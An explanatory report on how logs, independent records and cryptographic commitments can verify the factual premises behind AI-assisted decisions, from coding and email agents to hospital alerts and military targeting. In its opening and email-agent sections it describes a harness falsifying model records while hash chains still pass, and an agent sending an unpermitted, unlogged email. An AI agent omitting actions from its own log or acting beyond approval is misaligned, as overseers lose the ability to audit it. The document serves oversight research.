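*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this limit with AI agents that write and repair computer code. Such an agent runs inside a "harness", the software that passes messages to the model, carries out its requests and writes the record of the run. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and then made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had not produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness computed the hashes after falsifying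 the text.

Records can also be incomplete when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one request from the model at a time. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the whole reply, prompts the model to send only one, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. With one company's model, rejected replies of this or a similar kind were missing from the records of 19 out of 28 runs, and nothing in those records indicated a gap.

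Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records and asked people and language models whether anybody had altered them. A majority of the human readers recognised 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. The most cautious model recognised 49% and wrongly suspected 5%.

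Even a mathematical proof that a log is complete can cover only part of what matters. In *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, Sterling (2026) proves that a particular design records every decision its software makes. But the proof does not cover whether other software correctly records outside signals, such as the identification number another organization assigns to a security flaw. The hospital's sensor reading would be another such signal.

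### Claims about an email agent

Whether a log can settle a dispute also depends on how precisely the claim is stated. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues require a claim to name its policy and version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes each record. The auditor must be able to obtain those records and must set the rule for reaching a verdict before reading them.

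The claim "Our agent is safe" fails this test even without an audit. Guildford's statement to Parliament, "We do not use AI", also fails because it did not specify a period, a list of tools or a record that could confirm it. A claim that passes the test may still be impossible to settle if a necessary record is missing.

In the paper's main example, an invented firm states, "A person approves every external email." The auditable version covers only the emails with attachments that the firm's AI agent sent to outside addresses in March 2026, and it states that each complied with version 3 of policy P-7. Under P-7, a person must approve a permission before the agent sends the email, and the permission must name the recipient and the attachment's hash.

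Three systems write the records. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server logs the permissions, and a mail gateway logs everything that leaves the firm. The paper covers four situations besides the lost approval log described in the first section.

| What the auditor has | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's settings, which include an approval step | The March claim is undecidable | Settings don't show what the agent sent |
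| Three logs that agree on one email's recipient and attachment | This email complied | A person approved the permission at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15 |
| A confirmation in the agent's chat window, a delivery to a press address, and a complete permission log with no matching entry | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted | A click in the agent's own window is not a permission under P-7 |
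| An intact, signed agent log with three emails, and a gateway log with four | The fourth email is undecidable | Somebody else may have sent it from the same account |

A single prohibited email contradicts the claim about March. To support the claim, the auditor must find a permission for every email that left the firm.

The paper also proves that the agent's own log can never support such a claim. Suppose the log lists emails A and B, both sent with permission. The agent may have sent nothing else, or it may also have sent email C without permission and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be "undecidable". Hashes and signatures don't change this, because email C never entered the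 log.

Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent. Evidence from outside the agent's control must rule out an unrecorded violation. Where the policy requires approval, an independent record must show exactly what the person approved, such as the recipient and the attachment. And the auditor must test completeness separately from integrity. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee a verdict, and the proofs assume that the independent systems record accurately.

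So far, the evidence for the method is theoretical. Zhao and colleagues constructed all the email records for teaching, ran no agent, and state that they did not test the method. They propose a test in which researchers would plant known violations, delete some of the records and count how often auditors reached the right verdict. They also accept that a log cannot settle some claims. No log shows what the person who approved an email understood, and a policy such as "disclose no identifying information" requires somebody to interpret the text.

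Their examples concern what an agent did, but a factual premise can take much the same form. For the claim "refrigerator 3 was too warm for this vaccine on 3 March", the hospital would name the manufacturer's limit and the edition it comes from, the hours in question, the files from both thermometers and the company that maintains each one. It would also decide in advance what to conclude if the thermometers disagree. Otherwise, the hospital could rely on the thermometer that read 11 °C and the supplier on the one that read 6 °C.

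### What a second writer adds

In the email example, the mail gateway is useful because the agent can't influence what it records. Dai and colleagues built a similar second record for their coding agents, a ledger of every message between the harness and the model, the programs the harness started, and the files it changed. They then checked the ledger and the harness's own record against each other. An entry found only in the ledger suggests that the harness's record omits something, while an entry found only in the harness's record may be fabricated.

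In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before the agents ran. The comparison revealed 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records until the researchers added more exceptions. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to systems that run for months and draw on many databases.

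It also matters where the second writer gets its information. In another experiment, the researchers altered the output of a failed software test to show a pass before the output reached either the model or the harness's record. The ledger of messages therefore contained the same false result. But the ledger also recorded the code that each program returns when it finishes, and this code exposed the alteration in all 11 runs that had a failed test to hide.

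Ordinary equipment can play the same part in other settings:

- **A database** can log which entries it returned to the software and when. In the Minab case, such a log could show who opened the target entry before the strike and what it contained at the time.
- **A sensor** can sign each reading before sending it, so that nobody can change the figure on its way to the hospital's software without breaking the signature.
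- **A mail server** records when a message left, who received it and what was attached. In Birmingham, the email of 5 September showed when the silver commander received the Copilot results, whatever colleagues later told Guildford.

It also helps if the second copy belongs to another organisation. In the Carter Page case, the FBI lawyer could alter only his own copy of the other agency's email.

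Records written by different programs may still not be independent. If one administrator can edit both the hospital's alert log and its database log, that person can make them agree. If ten systems copy a reading of 11 °C from the same faulty sensor, they will all repeat the error, but a separate thermometer in the same refrigerator could reveal it.

### A sealed record for every decision

Tallam's architecture is meant for companies whose AI agents read documents and change records on behalf of staff. A control system decides what each agent may do and writes one sealed record per decision. Most of the record's six fields concern permission.

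| Field | What it contains | What a checker can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Composite principal | Everyone in the chain from the person who gave the task to the agent that acted, with the powers of each | Permission |
| Decision projection | Whether the system allowed, restricted, changed, delayed, referred or reversed the action | Permission |
| Policy clauses | The rules that led to this decision | Permission |
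| Realisation status | Whether the network, identity, device and data controls carried out the decision | Whether the permission controls worked |
| Correlation identifiers | References to the records of earlier and later steps | Finding other evidence, and noticing that a record is missing |
| Cryptographic binding | A signature and a link to the chain | Integrity of the other fields |

In the paper's worked example, an agent retrieves a quarterly financial report to summarise it. The sealed record shows that the agent was allowed to read finance documents, that the system replaced personal details with codes, and that it withdrew the agent's power to write to outside recipients. None of the six fields holds the report's text or the summary, so the record would be the same if the report gave sales growth of 2% and the agent wrote 12%.

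Tallam states that the architecture governs agents' actions, not the behaviour of the model, and does not present it as a check on content. For a disputed strike, such a record could establish who approved the target and under which rule, but it would not contain the evidence that the building was a military facility.

Correlation identifiers are the most useful field for someone checking facts, because they let an auditor see from one record that other steps should have left records too. If one of those records has disappeared, the auditor can report it missing instead of concluding that nothing happened.

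The design by Bindschaedler and colleagues records more of the evidence. Its eight fields include the outputs of other tools the agent relied on, the hashes of documents it retrieved, and the text shown to the person who approved the action. For batch 4471, the hashes would establish which version of the sensor file the software used, if the hospital had kept a copy to compare, and the approval text would establish whether the pharmacist saw more than a one-line summary. The design deliberately omits the model's written reasoning, partly because some AI companies may forbid customers to log it. This omission matters less than it may seem, because the written reasoning in Anthropic's experiment often left out what had influenced the models. Neither design has a field for contrary evidence.

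### Running the model again

An investigator who lacks the original output might try to recreate it by giving the model the same input, but the model is often no longer available. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), Anthropic retired every Claude 3 model between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice, and OpenAI scheduled GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and several others for shutdown on 23 October 2026. Requests to a retired online model fail, and users can't keep an old copy as they can with ordinary software.

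Research papers already have this problem. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,931 mentions of specific models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the company had retired the model by publication or was due to retire it within two years. One of the retired models is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic tested for the honesty of its reasoning in 2025 and withdrew in February 2026. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that four of the eight models it had measured were no longer available a month later.

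Lawsuits and inquiries can easily take longer than that. McMahon ruled on the humanities grants in May 2026, more than a year after Fox put his questions to ChatGPT. Organisations can avoid the problem by using open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and store.

Even if the model still exists, it may give a different answer when asked again. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Users can often make the software always pick the most probable token by setting the "temperature" to zero. However, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that online models' answers still vary at that setting.

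The remaining variation comes from rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can change the result. For example, if it adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. An online service processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of a batch can affect the order of the calculations. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and all the text after it may then differ.

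The blogger msuiche, in *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, reports that Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request to a large Qwen model 1,000 times and received 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, presented in 2025, found that changing the number or type of processors can also alter the output, especially in models that reason at length before answering.

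Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model. Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a smaller Qwen model by making the calculations independent of batch size, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The same work then took about 61.5% longer. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a later version, which can also repeat random choices if the user saves the "seed", the number from which the software generates them. An army or hospital that runs its own model could accept such a slowdown for important recommendations, but customers of an online service depend on what the provider offers.

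Even if rerunning the model gives exactly the same output, that shows only that this model produces this output from this input. The refrigerator may still have been at 6 °C. A different output does not prove that somebody forged the stored one, since ordinary variation could explain the difference. The raw output saved at the time is therefore still the best evidence of what the model produced.

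Repeated runs can still show whether a stored output is plausible. Suppose the hospital's record contains the advice to destroy batch 4471, but the same model never gives that advice in 300 independent runs with the recorded input. If the probability of that advice were 1% or more per run, it would be absent from all 300 runs in fewer than 5% of such tests (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). The investigator would then have good reason to suspect that the input was incomplete, that the provider had changed the model without notice, or that somebody had altered the output before the software sealed it.

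## Records of classified and covert operations

A saved output or a sealed log can settle a dispute only if someone outside the operation is allowed to read it. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a strike on a parked car killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing nearby. That month, US Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped identify the targets. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake.

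Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, asked whether AI had caused the error. According to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a Centcom spokesperson replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the technology officer had described.

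Both answers can be true if "no indication" means only that nobody found a mention of AI in the file. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target, so the lack of a mention is weak evidence that no AI was involved.

Outsiders may be unable to check a secret operation for three quite different reasons, and each needs its own remedy.

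| Obstacle | What law can do | What technique can do |
|---|---|---|
| The record exists, but few people may read it | Give access to cleared reviewers, who are people outside the operation authorised to see its classified records, and set a date for release | Prove later that nobody changed the record, or prove single facts about it without showing the rest |
| Several units or companies each hold a part | Entitle one reviewer to all the parts, and oblige contractors to keep theirs | Put the same reference number on every part, and count across units without pooling their files |
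| Nobody made a record | Require one for future operations | Make logging automatic from now on |

Centcom's answer could reflect any of these. One office may hold the list of targets the software flagged while another holds the file on al-Rawi's death, or nobody may have recorded which targets came from the software. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image recognition, announced in 2025 that it had created a standard disclosure for intelligence products made with AI. The disclosure will help an investigator only if somebody copies it into the file on the strike.

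### What a covert-action finding contains

US law requires a written record for covert action, which 50 U.S.C. § 3093 defines as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad when the government intends to keep its role hidden. The president must first sign a "finding", a determination that the action is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security.

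The finding must name every government agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it, and must state whether the president expects outsiders, such as a foreign government, to do so. It can't authorise anything that breaks the Constitution or a US statute. In an emergency the president may decide before the finding is written, but somebody must record the decision at the time and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours.

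A finding also can't approve something that has already happened, a rule Congress added in 1991 after the Iran-Contra affair. In December 1985, President Reagan had signed a finding that retroactively approved the CIA's help with a shipment of missiles to Iran. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, later testified that he had destroyed it. The present law protects against missing or backdated authorisations.

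A presidential finding is much less useful for checking facts. Suppose a finding authorises the CIA to disrupt a hostile state's missile programme, and two years later officers sabotage a lorry because software has identified its cargo as guidance parts. The finding establishes who approved the campaign and why, but contains nothing about the lorry, which nobody knew about when the president signed. The finding would still be accurate and valid if the cargo turned out to be dental equipment.

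The same statute requires agencies to keep the intelligence committees informed of covert actions, including significant failures, and to supply information about them on request, with due regard for protecting sources and methods. In extraordinary circumstances the president may limit notice of a finding to eight congressional leaders. A committee could ask for the evidence about the lorry, but the statute doesn't require anyone to keep it.

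Many secret strikes have no presidential finding, because the legal definition of covert action excludes "traditional" military activities. A special forces raid, for example, can be highly classified without being covert action.

### When a court can't see the evidence

In a lawsuit, the government can withhold evidence by claiming the state secrets privilege. The head of the department concerned must consider the matter personally and make a formal claim, and the judge then decides whether disclosure would create a reasonable danger to national security. If the judge finds that it would, the evidence stays out of the case however badly the other side needs it, and sometimes the case can't continue without it.

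In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the leading decision on such claims, the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold an accident report without reading it. A military aircraft had crashed in 1948 while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board had asked for the report. The families found a declassified copy about half a century later and argued that it revealed poor maintenance and no secrets. An appeals court declined to reopen the case in 2005, reasoning that the Air Force might genuinely have feared exposing how the aircraft worked.

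A judge who read the report in private might have helped the widows, but better record-keeping would not have, because the report had survived intact. The Pentagon could make a similar claim over the target entry for the Minab school if Iran's legal action ever reaches the evidence stage before an American judge.

### *Latif v. Obama*

The government has to produce evidence to keep someone in detention. When that evidence is a secret report, a court has to decide how far to trust it, as the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., had to in *Latif v. Obama* (2011).

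Adnan Farhan Abd Al Latif, a Yemeni, was captured near the Afghan-Pakistani border in late 2001, and the US military took him to Guantanamo Bay. He said he had travelled to the region for free medical treatment for an old head injury. The government said he had trained and fought with the Taliban. Its case depended mainly on one intelligence report, which summarised what Latif had supposedly told his questioners.

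A district judge ordered Latif's release in 2010. He doubted that the report accurately reflected Latif's words, found nothing that corroborated its incriminating parts, and considered Latif's explanation plausible.

The appeals court set that ruling aside by two votes to one. Courts normally presume that officials do their duties properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise, and the majority applied this "presumption of regularity" to the intelligence report. The majority presumed that the official had correctly identified the speaker and accurately summarised what he said, but not that the speaker had told the truth.

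*Latif* draws a distinction close to the one between a supported premise and a true one. Suppose a report reads, "Detainee 40 said that the brothers store rifles in the mill." Under *Latif*, a judge would begin by assuming that detainee 40 said this. The judge would still have to ask whether the rifles were there, since detainee 40 could have lied or been mistaken.

The distinction gave Latif little protection because he was both the speaker and the man whose detention was in dispute. Once the judge presumed that Latif had described joining the Taliban, Latif had to explain away an apparent confession. He could rebut the presumption, but that required evidence about how the report was written, and the government held that evidence.

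Judge David Tatel dissented, arguing that courts had developed the presumption for routine records, such as tax receipts and court dockets, which officials produce by a familiar and reliable process. Officials had produced the report in this case in the confusion of war, by a secret method that the judges knew almost nothing about. The speaker's words had passed through an interpreter and a note-taker, and much of the text was blacked out. In Tatel's view, the court had relieved the government of having to show that its main evidence was reliable.

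The majority argued, on practical grounds, that intelligence officers can't return from the field to testify about every interview, and that a court that distrusted all such reports could rarely uphold a detention. But the reason to trust an official record is that we know how officials make it, and the judges knew very little about how officials had made this one. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2012. Latif died at Guantanamo that September, before the district court had reconsidered his case.

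*Latif* predates reports written with chatbots. If an officer signed a summary that software had drafted, the government could argue that the officer had adopted it as an official act. A detainee's lawyer could reply that a signature doesn't show that anyone compared the summary with the interview. The recording, the interpreter's version and the first draft would let a cleared judge make that comparison instead of presuming that the summary matches the interview. The decision binds the trial judges in Washington who hear Guantanamo cases, but courts elsewhere can reject its reasoning.

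### The Pentagon's rules on AI that recommends targets

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the directive doesn't cover software that analyses intelligence, generates target recommendations or ranks courses of action.

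They attribute the gap to an assumption that such software preserves human judgment because a person still decides. In their view, the software shapes the decision beforehand by determining which options the person sees and in what order. A commander who receives a ranked list of 20 buildings can reject any of them, but may never learn about the evidence against the one at the top.

The memo recommends bringing decision support under the directive. A named person in the chain of command would be accountable for each engagement, operators would carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage, and the military would preserve logs and the model's written reasoning. The named person and the logs would make later investigations easier. The written reasoning deserves less weight, as Anthropic's experiment with planted hints showed, and an investigator would learn more from the input and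 the source images.

The Pentagon maintains that people make the decisions and that existing law is sufficient. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth telling senators, "AI is not making lethal decisions." A Pentagon official added that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using AI lawfully. This position has some merit, because a commander who must answer for a strike has a reason to question the evidence, and separate rules for software could let people blame the machine.

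But this position doesn't settle what the responsible person must write down. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. Nobody can answer that years later without knowing what was on the commander's screen. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar point at a congressional hearing in September: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

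Pentagon under-secretary Emil Michael told a Senate subcommittee in May that the governance framework "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. But he was answering a question about autonomous weapons, so his remark is not a promise that an update would cover software that only recommends actions.

The Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties don't have to state whether AI contributed to an incident. At the September hearing, Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA proposed requiring this. Even the existing records are at risk. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general found that funding for a platform for managing civilian harm data had ended and that the senior committee overseeing the work had stopped meeting.

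### The senators' letter and the defence bills

In September 2026 three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. They asked both men to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate the Minab strike and the aborted ship boarding, according to Gulf News' *Senators demand full access for watchdogs to review AI use*. They also wanted the inspectors to find out whether other serious failures had occurred without becoming public.

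Security clearance does not guarantee an inspector access. The law allows a defence secretary to stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining operational plans, intelligence and other sensitive matters when national security requires it, but the secretary must then give Congress the reasons.

Warner, Reed and Coons hold leading positions on the committees for intelligence, the armed services and defence spending. Yet their letter relied on press reports for both incidents. This may mean the agencies had told them little, but senators also have to write this way in a public letter to avoid revealing classified briefings. The Gulf News account contains no reply from Hegseth or Clayton.

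The letter also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, President Biden's October 2024 policy on AI in national security. The accompanying framework required agencies to list their high-impact uses of AI every year and assess the risks. An inspector could have learned from such a list that a command used AI to find targets in a given year, but not which image a particular strike was based on. Restoring the memorandum would therefore solve only part of the problem.

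Congress may add new rules on AI to the annual defence bill for 2027. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version on 4 June by 44 votes to 12. That version includes a programme to report and track AI incidents across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that it would also require guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force.

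On 15 June the Senate Armed Services Committee reported its own bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). It would require the relevant systems to "maintain records of target selection data and logic", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This requirement comes closest to a duty to keep evidence, but its effect would depend on what counts as data. An inspector could check whether a satellite image supported the target entry if the data included the image and its date, but not if they included only the coordinates and a score.

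A duty to report incidents also works only after somebody notices one. The House's programme would not capture a strike on the wrong building that nobody reported, while the Senate's wording would require a record for every target. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include safeguards in the final bill.

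### What the AI companies can see

When a prompt is missing from the records of a classified system, the company that made the model may have no copy to give investigators. With an ordinary online chatbot, investigators can often recover the prompt from the company, at least for a while.

Anthropic went to court in March 2026 after the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. The government had portrayed the company as a possible saboteur, and one question was whether it could interfere with military operations. Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, stated in a court filing that its staff could not log in to military systems to change Claude or switch it off, and that the company could not see what military users typed. This statement helped Anthropic's case, but it also means that the company probably could not tell an investigator what anyone asked Claude about a particular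 target.

OpenAI described a different arrangement when it announced its own agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026. Its models would run only in the cloud with the company's safety controls, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would stay involved. Those staff might see more, but the announcement didn't promise that they would keep records for investigators.

The evidence for one recommendation can therefore be spread over several organisations. The server logs may be with a cloud company, the ranking of targets in Palantir's software, the images with an intelligence agency and the approval with a military command. Each organisation can truthfully reply that it doesn't have the full record. A contract can prevent this by stating who keeps the prompt, the output and the retrieved data, for how long, and under which reference number. The contract also has to give a cleared reviewer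 the right to collect these records, because otherwise every holder can refer the reviewer to another.

### Committing to a secret text

A cryptographic commitment makes it possible to keep a record secret now and prove later that nobody changed it. It uses the hashes described in the previous section, with one addition.

A military unit planning to strike a warehouse might record the premise "Site 27 stores rockets. Newest image: 2 May." The unit could publish the hash of this premise and keep the text secret, but an enemy might guess the text. If there were 2,000 possible sites, 50 likely descriptions and 60 possible image dates, the enemy would have 6,000,000 versions to try. An ordinary computer can hash them all in seconds, and the version whose hash matched would reveal the target.

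The unit therefore adds a random value, a long string of letters and digits that nobody can guess. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

- Secret text: "Site 27 stores rockets. Newest image: 2 May."
- Random value: 9k2f
- Hash of the two together: b81d
- Published at 05:00 on 4 May: b81d

A random value of 256 bits has 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possibilities, far too many for the enemy to try with each sentence it guesses. In 2031 the unit releases the sentence and the random value. Anyone can then hash them together and check that the result, b81d, matches the code published before the strike. The unit can't claim instead that it had described the site as a barracks, because it could not find a random value that makes that text also hash to b81d.

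| Question about the strike | What the opened commitment proves |
|---|---|
| Had the unit written this premise down before the strike? | Yes, by 05:00 on 4 May |
| Has anybody changed the wording since? | No |
| Did the image support the premise? | Nothing, unless the commitment also covers the image and somebody can examine it |
| Did the warehouse contain rockets? | Nothing |
| Did anyone hold evidence against the premise? | Nothing, unless the unit included it |

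A commitment would rule out an explanation invented after the strike. It would not have corrected the entry for the Minab school, because the unit would have committed to a false classification and later proved that it had sincerely recorded that classification.

A dishonest unit could also publish two commitments, one calling the site a rocket store and the other a barracks, and later open whichever suited it. To prevent this, the rules must allow exactly one commitment for each numbered strike. They must also set a date for opening it, since a unit could otherwise never open an embarrassing commitment.

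Publishing hashes as strikes happen would reveal the pace of operations. The unit could instead combine each day's records in a Merkle tree and publish one top hash at a fixed hour, even on days without strikes. This would give weaker proof of timing, because a hash published at midnight can't show whether somebody wrote the premise before or after a strike at 06:00.

### Sealed orders, hidden facts and joint counts

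Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system of this kind for American courts. Investigators often obtain sealed court orders for emails and other electronic data, and judges can forbid the company that supplies the data from telling its customer. The public therefore has little idea how many such orders exist or whether investigators stay within them.

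In the design, judges publish commitments to their orders on a shared public ledger, investigators to their requests, and companies to their responses. The investigators then add a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a request matches the order without revealing anything else about either.

A familiar illustration uses a red ball and a green ball that look identical to a colour-blind friend. You claim that they differ. The friend hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red. The researchers used a form of proof that needs no such exchange, so anyone can check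 the published proof later.

For a secret strike, such a proof could show that the image date in the committed record was less than a year before the strike, without revealing the date or the place. It could also show that an authorised officer had signed the record or that the field for contrary evidence was not empty. But the proof can check only what somebody entered. If an analyst typed 2025 beside an image from 2019, the proof would still confirm that the recorded date met the rule. Similarly, if the record calls a building a naval facility, software can't prove from that record whether the building is a school.

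Frankle and colleagues also use a technique called secure multi-party computation, which lets courts publish combined totals without disclosing their individual numbers. Suppose courts A, B and C issued 12, 7 and 20 sealed orders. Each court splits its number into three random-looking parts and gives one part to each of three counters. The counters keep only the last two digits of every sum.

| | Counter 1 | Counter 2 | Counter 3 | Sum of the parts | Last two digits |
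|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court A | 45 | 80 | 87 | 212 | 12 |
| Court B | 30 | 91 | 86 | 207 | 07 |
| Court C | 66 | 9 | 45 | 120 | 20 |
| Counter's total, last two digits | 41 | 80 | 18 | 139 | 39 |

The counters add their totals and get 39, the correct number of orders. No counter can work out any court's figure from the parts it received. In the paper, judges across the country divide their figures among the twelve regional courts of appeals. The researchers showed with a prototype that the method is fast enough for the whole federal judiciary.

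Secretive military units could use the same method to publish how many strikes relied on AI without revealing which ones. The method would suit a record split among compartments, provided that every unit had noted its use of AI. Without those entries, Centcom could not calculate a total.

Missing records are also easier to detect in the courts than in a military command, because a sealed order involves a judge, an agency and a company with different interests. If the company commits to a response and no judge has committed to an order, the gap is visible. A single military command may choose a target, strike it and write the only record. Logs kept by an ammunition depot or an allied air-traffic controller could help reveal an unrecorded strike, but only if a cleared reviewer could obtain them.

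That reviewer is also the only person in these designs who can compare a premise with its evidence. An inspector general could open the committed record, confirm that it matches the published code, examine the image and publish a short verdict, such as "supported" or "no supporting document found". The public would still have to trust the inspector's judgment, but would no longer need the military's word that the inspector saw the original record.

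### What outsiders established in Somalia

People outside the government can still count strikes and deaths without official records. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars' archive to examine the period when Project Maven reached Somalia. Project Maven is the Pentagon programme whose image recognition now feeds the Maven Smart System. A book by the journalist Katrina Manson dates the programme's arrival in Somalia to December 2017. The number of US strikes that Maven assisted remains classified.

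The Intercept published the study jointly with Airwars, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises its figures.

| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
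| Deaths per strike (calculated) | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Deaths rose by a factor of 3.2, mostly because the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4. Deaths per strike rose by a factor of 1.3. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. If the fractions stand for 9 strikes out of 64 and 31 out of 153, a gap at least this large would occur more than a quarter of the time even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

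Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that no civilian would be harmed. Lower-ranking commanders could also now approve strikes. Either change could have raised both the number of strikes and the risk of each. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but we can't tell from them whether Maven caused the deaths.

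Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians, but outsiders can't test that claim. One extra entry in each strike's record, stating whether AI helped find the target, would let researchers compare strikes with and without that help in the same months under the same rules. The comparison would still need care, because commanders might have used the software for harder cases, but it would be far better than comparing two periods.

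Local reports can't always establish whether a strike killed civilians, even when the military confirms the strike. US Africa Command confirmed strikes near the Somali town of Jamaame on 14 and 15 November 2025, but found too little evidence to link them to reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths. According to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*, the command didn't say whether it had interviewed any witnesses. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 civilian deaths there, but dated them to 16 to 18 November and attributed them to both air strikes and ground fighting. Matching deaths to strikes would require the military's times and coordinates as well as witnesses' accounts.

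One well-documented case can show more about a premise than the totals do. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told NPR that they were farm workers on their way home.

The software correctly detected a vehicle. The attack also depended on the premise that the people inside were a threat, and the public information about the detection doesn't show what evidence the commander had for that. Maven's part in the attack became known only in 2026, through Manson's book. The military rejected Barakat's claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review it opened after NPR investigated.

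## What a sufficient record contains, and how it marks what cannot be checked

In most of the cases so far, people who tried to check a premise lacked some piece of evidence, such as the ground commander's reasons for the attack on the vehicle in Syria, and the missing piece differed from case to case. The record proposed here has nine fields, each of which would fill a gap that at least one of those cases exposed. No law or standard discussed above requires all nine.

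| Field | What staff or software should keep | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | One claim of fact in one sentence, with its place and time | A reviewer can't compare "temperature exceeded" with any file |
| Source snapshot | A copy of the source as it was, with the relevant passage marked | The reviewer opens a link and finds another page, or none |
| Dates | When somebody observed the fact, and when new evidence last confirmed it | An old image looks as reliable as a new one, as at Minab |
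| Model input and output | Everything the model received, and its raw answer | The reviewer can't tell whether the model misread a contract or never received the page with the price |
| Model and prompt version | The model, its settings and the version of its standing instructions | The organisation can't find other advice that the same faulty prompt produced |
| Contrary evidence | What counted against the premise, which systems staff searched and which they did not | "None found" may mean that nobody looked |
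| Approver's view | A copy of what the approver saw, and a list of the files they opened | The approval may rest on the evidence or on a one-line summary |
| Action taken | What people did, when, and how it differed from the advice | The reviewer can't tell whether anyone followed the advice, as with some of the VA contracts |
| Later outcome | What people learned afterwards, under its own date | Nobody connects a bad result with the premise behind it |

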